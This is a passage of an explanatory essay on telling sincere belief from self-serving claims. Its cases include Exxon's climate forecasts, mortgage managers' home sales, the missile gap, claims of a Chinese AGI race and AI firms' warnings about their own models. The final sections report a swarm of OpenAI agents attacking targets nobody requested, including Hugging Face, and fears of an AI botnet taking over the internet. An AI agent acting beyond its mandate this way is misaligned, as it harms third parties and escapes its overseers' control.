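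The company's public claims were wrong on the evidence available at the time, since its own scientists' range of uncertainty excluded the possibility that people weren't warming the planet. The comparison with outside scientists also rules out the innocent explanation that the company had worse information than everyone else.

It is harder to show what the executives believed. Exxon's managers heard the warnings. James Black, one of the company's scientists, briefed its management committee in 1977, and the 1982 forecast circulated widely among managers. A 1988 memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. But an executive who honestly thought the scientists were wrong might have written the same memo. The internal forecasts also date from 1977 to 1985, at least 14 years before Raymond's remark, and the company published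 its later ones. The study is therefore strong evidence that the company misled the public, but weaker evidence that any particular executive was lying.

Supran and colleagues have a stake in the issue. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies, and have supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. This is a reason to be cautious about their interpretation of ExxonMobil's motives. It matters less for their account of its forecasts, which anyone can check against the documents.

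### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. House prices in 20 large American metro areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. Many people suspect that the bankers saw the crash coming and kept selling anyway, and some bankers called the securities garbage in emails that surfaced in lawsuits.

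Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this suspicion by looking at what such people did with their own homes. They picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006, and traced their property dealings through public records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't practise property law. The analysts worked at similar firms and also earned bonuses during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

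If the mortgage managers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more.

| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home, in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010, in percentage points | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

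The last row compares each group's returns with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age, the mortgage managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Managers whose firms created and sold the securities did 6 points worse than managers whose firms bought them, although the sellers are the ones critics most often accuse of knowing. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, also did worse than those at firms that held up best.

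The managers may have bought more homes simply because they were richer. Among those who bought homes, the average income on mortgage applications was 37 percent higher in 2004–2006 than in the previous four years for the managers, and 16 percent higher for the analysts. But managers who expected the mortgage business to collapse would also have expected their bonuses to stop, and would have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average home the managers bought rose from 3.2 times their income before the boom to 3.4 times during it. They then sold many of the homes they had bought at the peak.

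This is good evidence that most of the managers didn't foresee a general crash. It is weaker evidence that they were honest about the securities themselves, because a trader could think a particular bundle of loans was garbage without expecting prices to fall in his own neighbourhood. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether any managers had protected themselves by betting against housing in other ways, and an average can hide a few who knew a crash was coming. The paper leaves open whether anyone could have identified the bubble from the information available. If nobody could, the managers' optimism was wrong in hindsight but doesn't count as a mistaken belief by the standard used here.

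People's personal investments are a less useful test of what they believe about the most extreme AI risks. Someone who expected a housing crash could sell a house and keep the proceeds, but nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet on human extinction. An employee who keeps shares in an AI company may think the technology is safe or expect to get rich before it becomes dangerous. A willingness to give up money for a belief, which Kokotajlo showed when he left OpenAI, is more informative.

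### Which agencies saw a missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental nuclear missiles. This "missile gap" is an unusually good test of whether agencies make errors that favor their own budgets. Several agencies with different interests in the answer estimated the number of Soviet missiles from much the same evidence, and the true number eventually became known.

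The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force would justify both. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a small Soviet force suited them better. The CIA had no weapons to buy, but its analysts were eager for a larger role in military intelligence.

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they set out three possible Soviet programmes in their joint estimate, and each agency chose the one it thought most likely. The State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* gives their choices for mid-1963. The later forecasts and the true numbers come from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and documents edited by Bird and Bird, two retired CIA analysts.

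| Forecast of Soviet missile launchers | Air Force | CIA director or main estimate | Army and Navy | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made August 1960, for mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
| Made June 1961, for mid-1961 | at least 120 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| Made June 1961, for mid-1962 | 300 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| Made June 1961, for mid-1963 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The estimates fall in exactly the order we would expect if the agencies' budgets had shaped them. But three positions can fall in only six orders, so this would happen by chance one time in six. The order can therefore raise the odds of a budget explanation at most sixfold, and the 1961 forecasts add little because each agency was mostly revising its earlier view. The State Department's intelligence office also complicates the pattern, because it had no missiles to buy, yet in 1960 it expected a Soviet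 force between the CIA's figure and the Air Force's.

Budgets also can't explain why all the agencies' forecasts were too high. The Army and Navy had reason to guess low, yet their 1960 forecast was more than twice the true number. All the agencies faced the same Soviet secrecy, and all had heard the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boast in 1959 that his factories were mass-producing the missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the scare but didn't cause it, and blames the impression Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on everyone. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, but the Army and Navy figures support its argument. Self-interest better explains why the Air Force's figure was so much higher than the others.

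The agencies' responses to contrary evidence are more revealing. In early 1960 a joint working group examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have based missiles. It could confirm only one, the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a programme as large as the estimates implied would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Army argued in a footnote to the August estimate that ignoring such negative evidence was leading to exaggeration. The Air Force replied that spy planes hadn't yet photographed much of the Soviet Union, which was true. But in those six months, with no new sites confirmed, it raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700.

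The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, describes an earlier case of people keeping a conclusion after the evidence for it had failed. In the mid-1950s the Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 500 long-range bombers within a few years. It assumed that the factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and saw some ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built the planes in batches of five, and so was building only half as many as the Air Force assumed. The Air Force said the sample was too small. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the estimators dropped the large bomber forecast. In November they estimated that the Soviets could have 500 missiles instead.

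This looks like a strategic argument, in which the policy stays the same and only the reason for it changes. Kaplan says that Air Force intelligence officers were under constant pressure to make their estimates fit the budget. But he reports that the CIA's analysts accepted the new figure because they too were sure that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to attack the United States. That assumption was ideological, and people who gained nothing from it shared it. Even George Keegan, one of the most extreme alarmists, may have been sincere. As an intelligence officer in the Air Force's bomber command, he gave briefings claiming that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Kaplan describes him as a true believer in a method he had learned early in his career, which was to imagine what horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then look for the evidence.

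The Army and Navy weren't necessarily better analysts. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, so the Navy's low figure may have come partly from a habit of underrating the Soviets.

In September 1961, satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Only the Air Force dissented, and it still expected the Soviets to build missiles much faster than the other agencies predicted.

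Slanted estimates can also cause sincere errors among the people who rely on them. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation sponsored by the Air Force, received almost all its figures from the Air Force after 1958. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they checked their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles, because they didn't know that some agencies expected as few as 50. The analysts' private papers and investments would have shown that they were sincere, but not whether the Air Force believed the figures it gave them.

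### People who have persuaded themselves

A person who has persuaded himself, as the debaters did in 15 minutes, will pass most of these tests. His diary will match his speeches, and he will invest his own savings in his company. If he joined the industry young, he can point to a long record of saying the same thing. He will answer contrary evidence with arguments he finds convincing.

Suppose an observer starts by giving equal weight to three explanations of an executive's error: an innocent mistake, self-persuasion and a lie. The numbers here are again only illustrative. The observer then reads the executive's private messages and finds that they match his public statements. The chance of such a match is 90 percent if he made an innocent mistake or persuaded himself, and 10 percent if he lied. Next, the observer compares the executive's view with those of disinterested experts and finds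 that his error leans towards his company's interest. Perhaps 30 percent of innocent mistakes would lean that way, but 90 percent of errors from self-persuasion or lying would.

| | Innocent mistake | Self-persuasion | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After reading the private messages | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| After comparing him with disinterested experts | 23% | 69% | 8% |

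The private messages nearly rule out a lie but can't separate the other two explanations. Only the comparison with disinterested experts does that, and it depends heavily on the 30 percent figure. An observer can estimate such a figure for a large group by checking how often people with no stake make the same mistake, but for one executive's single opinion it is close to a guess. Even with 400 managers and two comparison groups, Cheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the managers missed the crash because they had no way of seeing it or because their bonuses made it easier not to look.

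## The claim that China is racing to build AGI

American politicians and technology executives often say that the United States is in an AI race with China. Some mean only that China's government and companies want to lead the world in AI, sell it abroad and use it in China's armed forces. Hardly anyone disputes that. Others mean that the Chinese state is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, because it expects whoever builds AGI first to dominate the world permanently.

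This second claim is true only if China's leaders have made AGI a goal, are committing enough resources to it, and are trying to reach it before the United States. A government could subsidise excellent AI companies without doing any of this. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory in AI from economic victory, which it compares to securing oil. A country that wants more productive factories has no particular need to reach AGI first.

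### From a 2017 plan to a Manhattan Project

In July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top Go player, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan, but the plan's economic targets were fairly ordinary. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely points out that it aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he puts at about $190 billion in today's money. He cites a market forecast of $224 billion for the American industry that year, so China could meet its target and still have a smaller AI industry than America.

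In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States wasn't ready for Chinese competition. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted the United States to stay several generations ahead of China in chips and AI, a policy known as "the Sullivan doctrine", according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026).

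Supporting the chip controls did not require believing that China was racing to build AGI. A government may want to keep the best chips from a military rival whatever the rival plans to do with them. But Transformer reports that worries about AGI were already part of the reason for the controls, and that these worries grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

AGI became the explicit goal in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation in its annual report, and USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains it, also proposes multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

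The chapter contains plenty of evidence that China competes in AI. It cites the 2017 plan and a 2024 initiative called AI+, which aims to spread AI through the economy. It estimates that state-led investment in Chinese chips since 2014 had reached as much as $197.5 billion. It also describes Chinese work on unmanned weapons and other military uses of AI. But it places the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind their American peers.

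The commission said almost nothing about whether China was racing to build AGI. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, explained his reasoning in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them it had pulled ahead. This is a defensible reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence for Helberg's statement, because the argument would be equally strong if China weren't racing. The Air Force had reasoned in a similar way about unseen launch sites during the missile gap.

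### China's plans, money and computers

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is now the AI+ Initiative. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get many industries using AI, mostly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries benefit from technologies like these mainly by using them widely, so getting them a few months early matters less.

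Specialists on China have drawn the same conclusion. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

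In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is cautious language for a national priority, and the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous than "AGI".

China's spending doesn't look like a crash programme either. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The Chinese state has spent heavily on chips, but it was doing so by 2014, years before Washington began to worry about AGI, and chips also go into cars, phones and medical equipment.

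Most American developers expect to reach AGI by training models with more and more computing power. A government that shared this view and was in a hurry would gather its best chips in one place and give them to one or two teams. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to do this. The USCC's own evidence mostly supports this finding. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and the chief executive of one of them, Baidu, complained that so many models wasted computing power. At least 16 local governments were giving companies coupons for cheap access to state-run data centres.

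China is also building a national network to pool computing power from data centres across the country. In principle, this network could serve a single large project. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion in the programme behind it, and other investors had put in more than $28.4 billion. But the network is meant to broaden access to computing power, and the USCC lists latency, the delay in moving data over long distances, among the programme's problems.

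China's censors also slow its developers down. Before releasing a chatbot, a company must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the chatbot gives politically "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 questions the chatbot will refuse to answer. If China's leaders thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the world, they would have a strong reason to waive some of these requirements.

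### Signs that China may want AGI after all

Several Chinese executives, including the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said that their goal is AGI. A company's goal isn't state policy, but it can become so. OpenAI was pursuing AGI for years before a US federal commission recommended a national programme to build it, and Chinese founders could persuade their own government in the same way.

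The Chinese state also treats AI as strategically important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race is largely a fiction, but its notes also cite evidence against this. The state-owned Bank of China announced a 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) investment, and the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but it cites an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about it.

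Chinese companies have also built strong models despite the chip controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they adapted by using chips that the export rules still allowed, designing models that need less computing power and improving their software. Strong models show that China could take part in a race to AGI, but they are much weaker evidence that its government has entered one, because companies competing for customers would also build the best models they could. They do weaken the argument from spending, though, because a modest budget doesn't rule out a serious attempt if Chinese developers can build strong models for less money.

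The search for one giant computing cluster could also miss a Chinese AGI effort that took a different route. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If their view guided national policy, evidence of an AGI effort would show up in robotics laboratories.

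A supporter of the chip controls could also argue that China isn't racing because the controls work. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power makes no sense for Chinese laboratories that have fewer advanced chips and less capital. This argument would be a good defence of the controls, but anyone making it has to accept that China isn't racing.

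Rendall and colleagues judge only what China says and does in public, so a secret programme remains possible. They note, however, that AI development still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A large hidden project would also need many of the advanced chips that Chinese companies are already struggling to get. Some private testimony also suggests that China is not racing. Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had often predicted that China would overtake the West in science, met Chinese officials, investors and researchers in 2024. According to a summary by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Obsolete reprints, Hsu found that the Chinese had no interest in an AI arms race and were confident that they could let the Americans go first and catch up a few years later. This account is second-hand, but it counts for more because it went against what Hsu usually argued.

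When Helberg said in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, the public evidence didn't support him, so by the standard used here his belief was mistaken. He may have known of classified evidence, but Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies suggests that the commission wasn't relying on any. The evidence has since shifted a little in Helberg's favour, because AGI now appears in a five-year plan, but a promise to explore development paths falls well short of a race to build it.

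### A threat that sells

In 2017, seven years before the commission's report, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the New Yorker's report that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

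Of the statements in this case, Altman's looks most like a strategic misstatement, because it was specific, apparently baseless, and accompanied by a request for money. It could still have been an honest mistake if he had believed a rumour, and the official was inferring his motive. Private messages from 2017 showing what Altman had heard, and from whom, would help settle the question.

Mark Zuckerberg's views on China changed at a convenient time. In 2016, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he jogged in Tiananmen Square. In 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

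Defence contractors that sold AI told the Pentagon it needed more of it to counter China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. None of this shows that Wang was insincere, since someone who fears China has a good reason to start a company that arms the United States.

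Opponents of AI regulation also cited the threat of China. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race, and the group's chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

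In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Anthropic and Google also appealed to global competition in their submissions, and quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That warning is close to what China's 2017 plan says. A company can therefore say only that China competes in AI, leave readers to infer that China is racing to build AGI, and get much of the benefit of claiming it outright.

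Much of this history comes from *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. It traces how technology companies and investors used the idea of a race to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The Transformer article is by one of the paper's authors and draws heavily on it, so the two count as one source. Another author, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer.

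The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that works on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. As Open Philanthropy, it funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that the article says appear to have shaped Biden's China policy. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer is therefore criticising people its own funder supported, which makes that part of its account more credible. But a foundation concerned about catastrophe might also welcome an argument against racing.

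### What officials feared

Biden's officials seem to have believed in the race. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), two journalists who had spoken to them for years describe what they said when they weren't being quoted by name. In public the officials also talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs. In private they were "unusually blunt" that every move aimed to stop China from getting ahead, and that nothing else mattered. If the race had been a slogan for voters, they should have cared about it less in private. (Officials choose what to tell journalists even on background, so this is weaker evidence than their own emails would be.)

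Their fear rested on an idea called decisive strategic advantage: whoever builds AGI first could gain enough power to dominate everyone else permanently. The argument depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research itself. If progress follows a steady doubling, and the rival is on the same path but some months behind, then

leader's advantage = 2^(months ahead ÷ months per doubling)

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If AI takes over the research and capability starts to double every month, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, because capability has no agreed unit, but they show why people who expected a sudden takeoff thought a small lead could be decisive.

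A large lead in AI doesn't automatically make a country more powerful than its rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Others think that spies would soon erase any advantage, and Axios points out that Russia quickly matched the American atomic bomb. Gwern asks what a country would do with a one-year lead, since its rivals would soon have AGI too unless it was willing to sabotage, attack or buy them off during that year.

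Officials who believed AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage had little reason to ask how likely it was that China was racing, because if losing would be permanent, even a small chance of a race seems to justify almost any effort to win. They may also have assumed that Chinese leaders saw AGI as they did. Transformer describes Americans as projecting their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. People can make this mistake without a financial motive, and it is easy to make in Washington, where the most prominent AI companies all talk about AGI.

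The belief outlasted the Biden administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column (June 2025) calls fear of a world dominated by communist China one of the few beliefs that Biden and Donald Trump share.

### One race, opposite chip policies

Biden's administration used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while Trump's has used it to justify selling them. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting that stack, which includes chips, data storage and AI models, as the administration's new priority. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

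Two people could honestly disagree about selling chips to China because they expect AGI at different times. Someone who expects it within a few years, and thinks the first country to build it will gain a permanent advantage, should want to deny China chips. Someone who thinks AGI is far off should worry more about market share, because Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will develop their own. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration's willingness to sell chips fits that view, and would be very odd if the administration thought it was in a race to AGI.

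Among companies, though, views about how to win the race match business interests closely:

| Who | What they said competition with China required | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047 | Fewer rules for AI start-ups |
| OpenAI | More data centres, government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Computing power, customers and training data |
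| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Sales in China |

If the companies had set aside their own interests when working out what the race required, at least one would probably have reached an inconvenient answer. The table can't show whether they were lying or had persuaded themselves. It also leaves out views the companies held before they had anything to gain. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them.

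Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. His investments are good evidence that he expects AI to grow very fast, but not that he believes China is racing, because they would pay off just as well if only American companies were racing.

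### How the race could become real

Even if China isn't racing to build AGI, its leaders have to consider what the United States might do with AGI. They could sensibly race even if they thought lasting American dominance was fairly unlikely, just as a country might arm against a neighbour that probably won't attack. An American Manhattan Project for AGI would make that dominance seem much more likely. If China responded with its own programme, Americans would become more convinced that they had been right to race.

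The USCC says that American and allied export controls and China's own AI ambitions have sped up the development of China's chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including the Taiwan Strait.

Talk of a race also weakens people in China who want to slow down. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. American advocates of cooperation have a similar problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to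 call for international regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Even so, the two governments were considering formal talks on AI at about the same time.

If China begins a crash programme to build AGI, Helberg will appear to have been right, although the evidence in 2024 didn't support him. His critics will say that people like him caused it. Under both accounts, the programme would start after the American warnings, so its timing alone couldn't show which is correct. Records of what Chinese leaders thought the United States was planning would be much more useful, but they are unlikely to become public for decades.

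## AI companies' warnings that their own products are dangerous

Companies seldom warn the public that their own products are dangerous, but AI developers have done so since at least 2019. Enough time has now passed to judge the first famous warning.

### GPT-2 and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of English in a matching style. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. Many headlines left out these doubts and called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

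OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although misuse was clearly possible. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda.

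The harm probably wouldn't have occurred even without the delay. Two Brown University researchers published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and no visible wave of abuse followed in the ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. So OpenAI's fears about this model turned out to be excessive. They are harder to call a mistaken belief by the standard used here, because OpenAI had said it was unsure, and in February 2019 nobody had evidence of how people would use such a model.

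OpenAI had reasons to welcome the attention. It set up a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. It also had little to lose, because GPT-2 wasn't for sale. Either an honest company or a calculating one could therefore have given the same warning. There is some evidence that the fear was real, though. Alexander describes Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, as constantly insisting in those years that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

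When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it held back a product customers would have paid for. Its warning was also easier to test than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, because Anthropic described what its model could already do, while OpenAI was guessing what people might do with GPT-2. The June discoveries in secret government systems confirmed Anthropic's claim about the model's ability. But existing models could also find the security holes Anthropic had announced once someone pointed them at the right code, so the restriction probably protected software less than Anthropic suggested. It still offered some protection, because attackers without Mythos had to work out where to look.

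### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 110 million views, according to *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that most employees there agreed, and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at 10 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

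That Saturday Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower progress and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

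Amodei proposed three steps:

- every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where such agreements are "legally challenging";
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

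Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei didn't ask anyone to stop training models.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, and Altman added that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public at that moment. President Trump, however, complained on Sunday that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). By Monday he was calling AI risk a hoax and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy", and saying that he was a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

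Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke at the same San Francisco conference as Amodei. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), he told developers to "run as fast as you can." A few days later he told CBS that AI had no chance of ending the world by 2030. The title of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes his explanation for the warnings.

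On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic nevertheless went ahead with its planned public offering on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever.

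### What the companies might gain from fear

Critics of the industry have offered most of the possible answers to Trump's question. One is that warnings of danger are good advertising. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about AI agents escaping win press coverage and impress investors, and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. Serazio (2026) also thinks warnings of extinction can advertise the technology's power, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Stoller believes the companies need this publicity because they are probably unprofitable and face cheaper Chinese competitors.

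Coxon said in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This suggests that the executives weren't exaggerating to impress investors, because then they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, and he was trying to raise the alarm himself. But he was also accusing these executives of recklessness, so he had no obvious reason to make them look honest.

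American law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in its share prospectus, but this gives the company little reason to leave out risks that its leaders doubt. Investors sue over dangers that a company hid, and hardly ever over dangers that it listed but that never materialised, so lawyers include almost every risk they can think of. Even a warning about human extinction in Anthropic's prospectus would have carried little legal risk, and would therefore be weak evidence that the company's leaders believed it. A promise that its models were safe would have been legally riskier, and therefore better evidence of what they believed.

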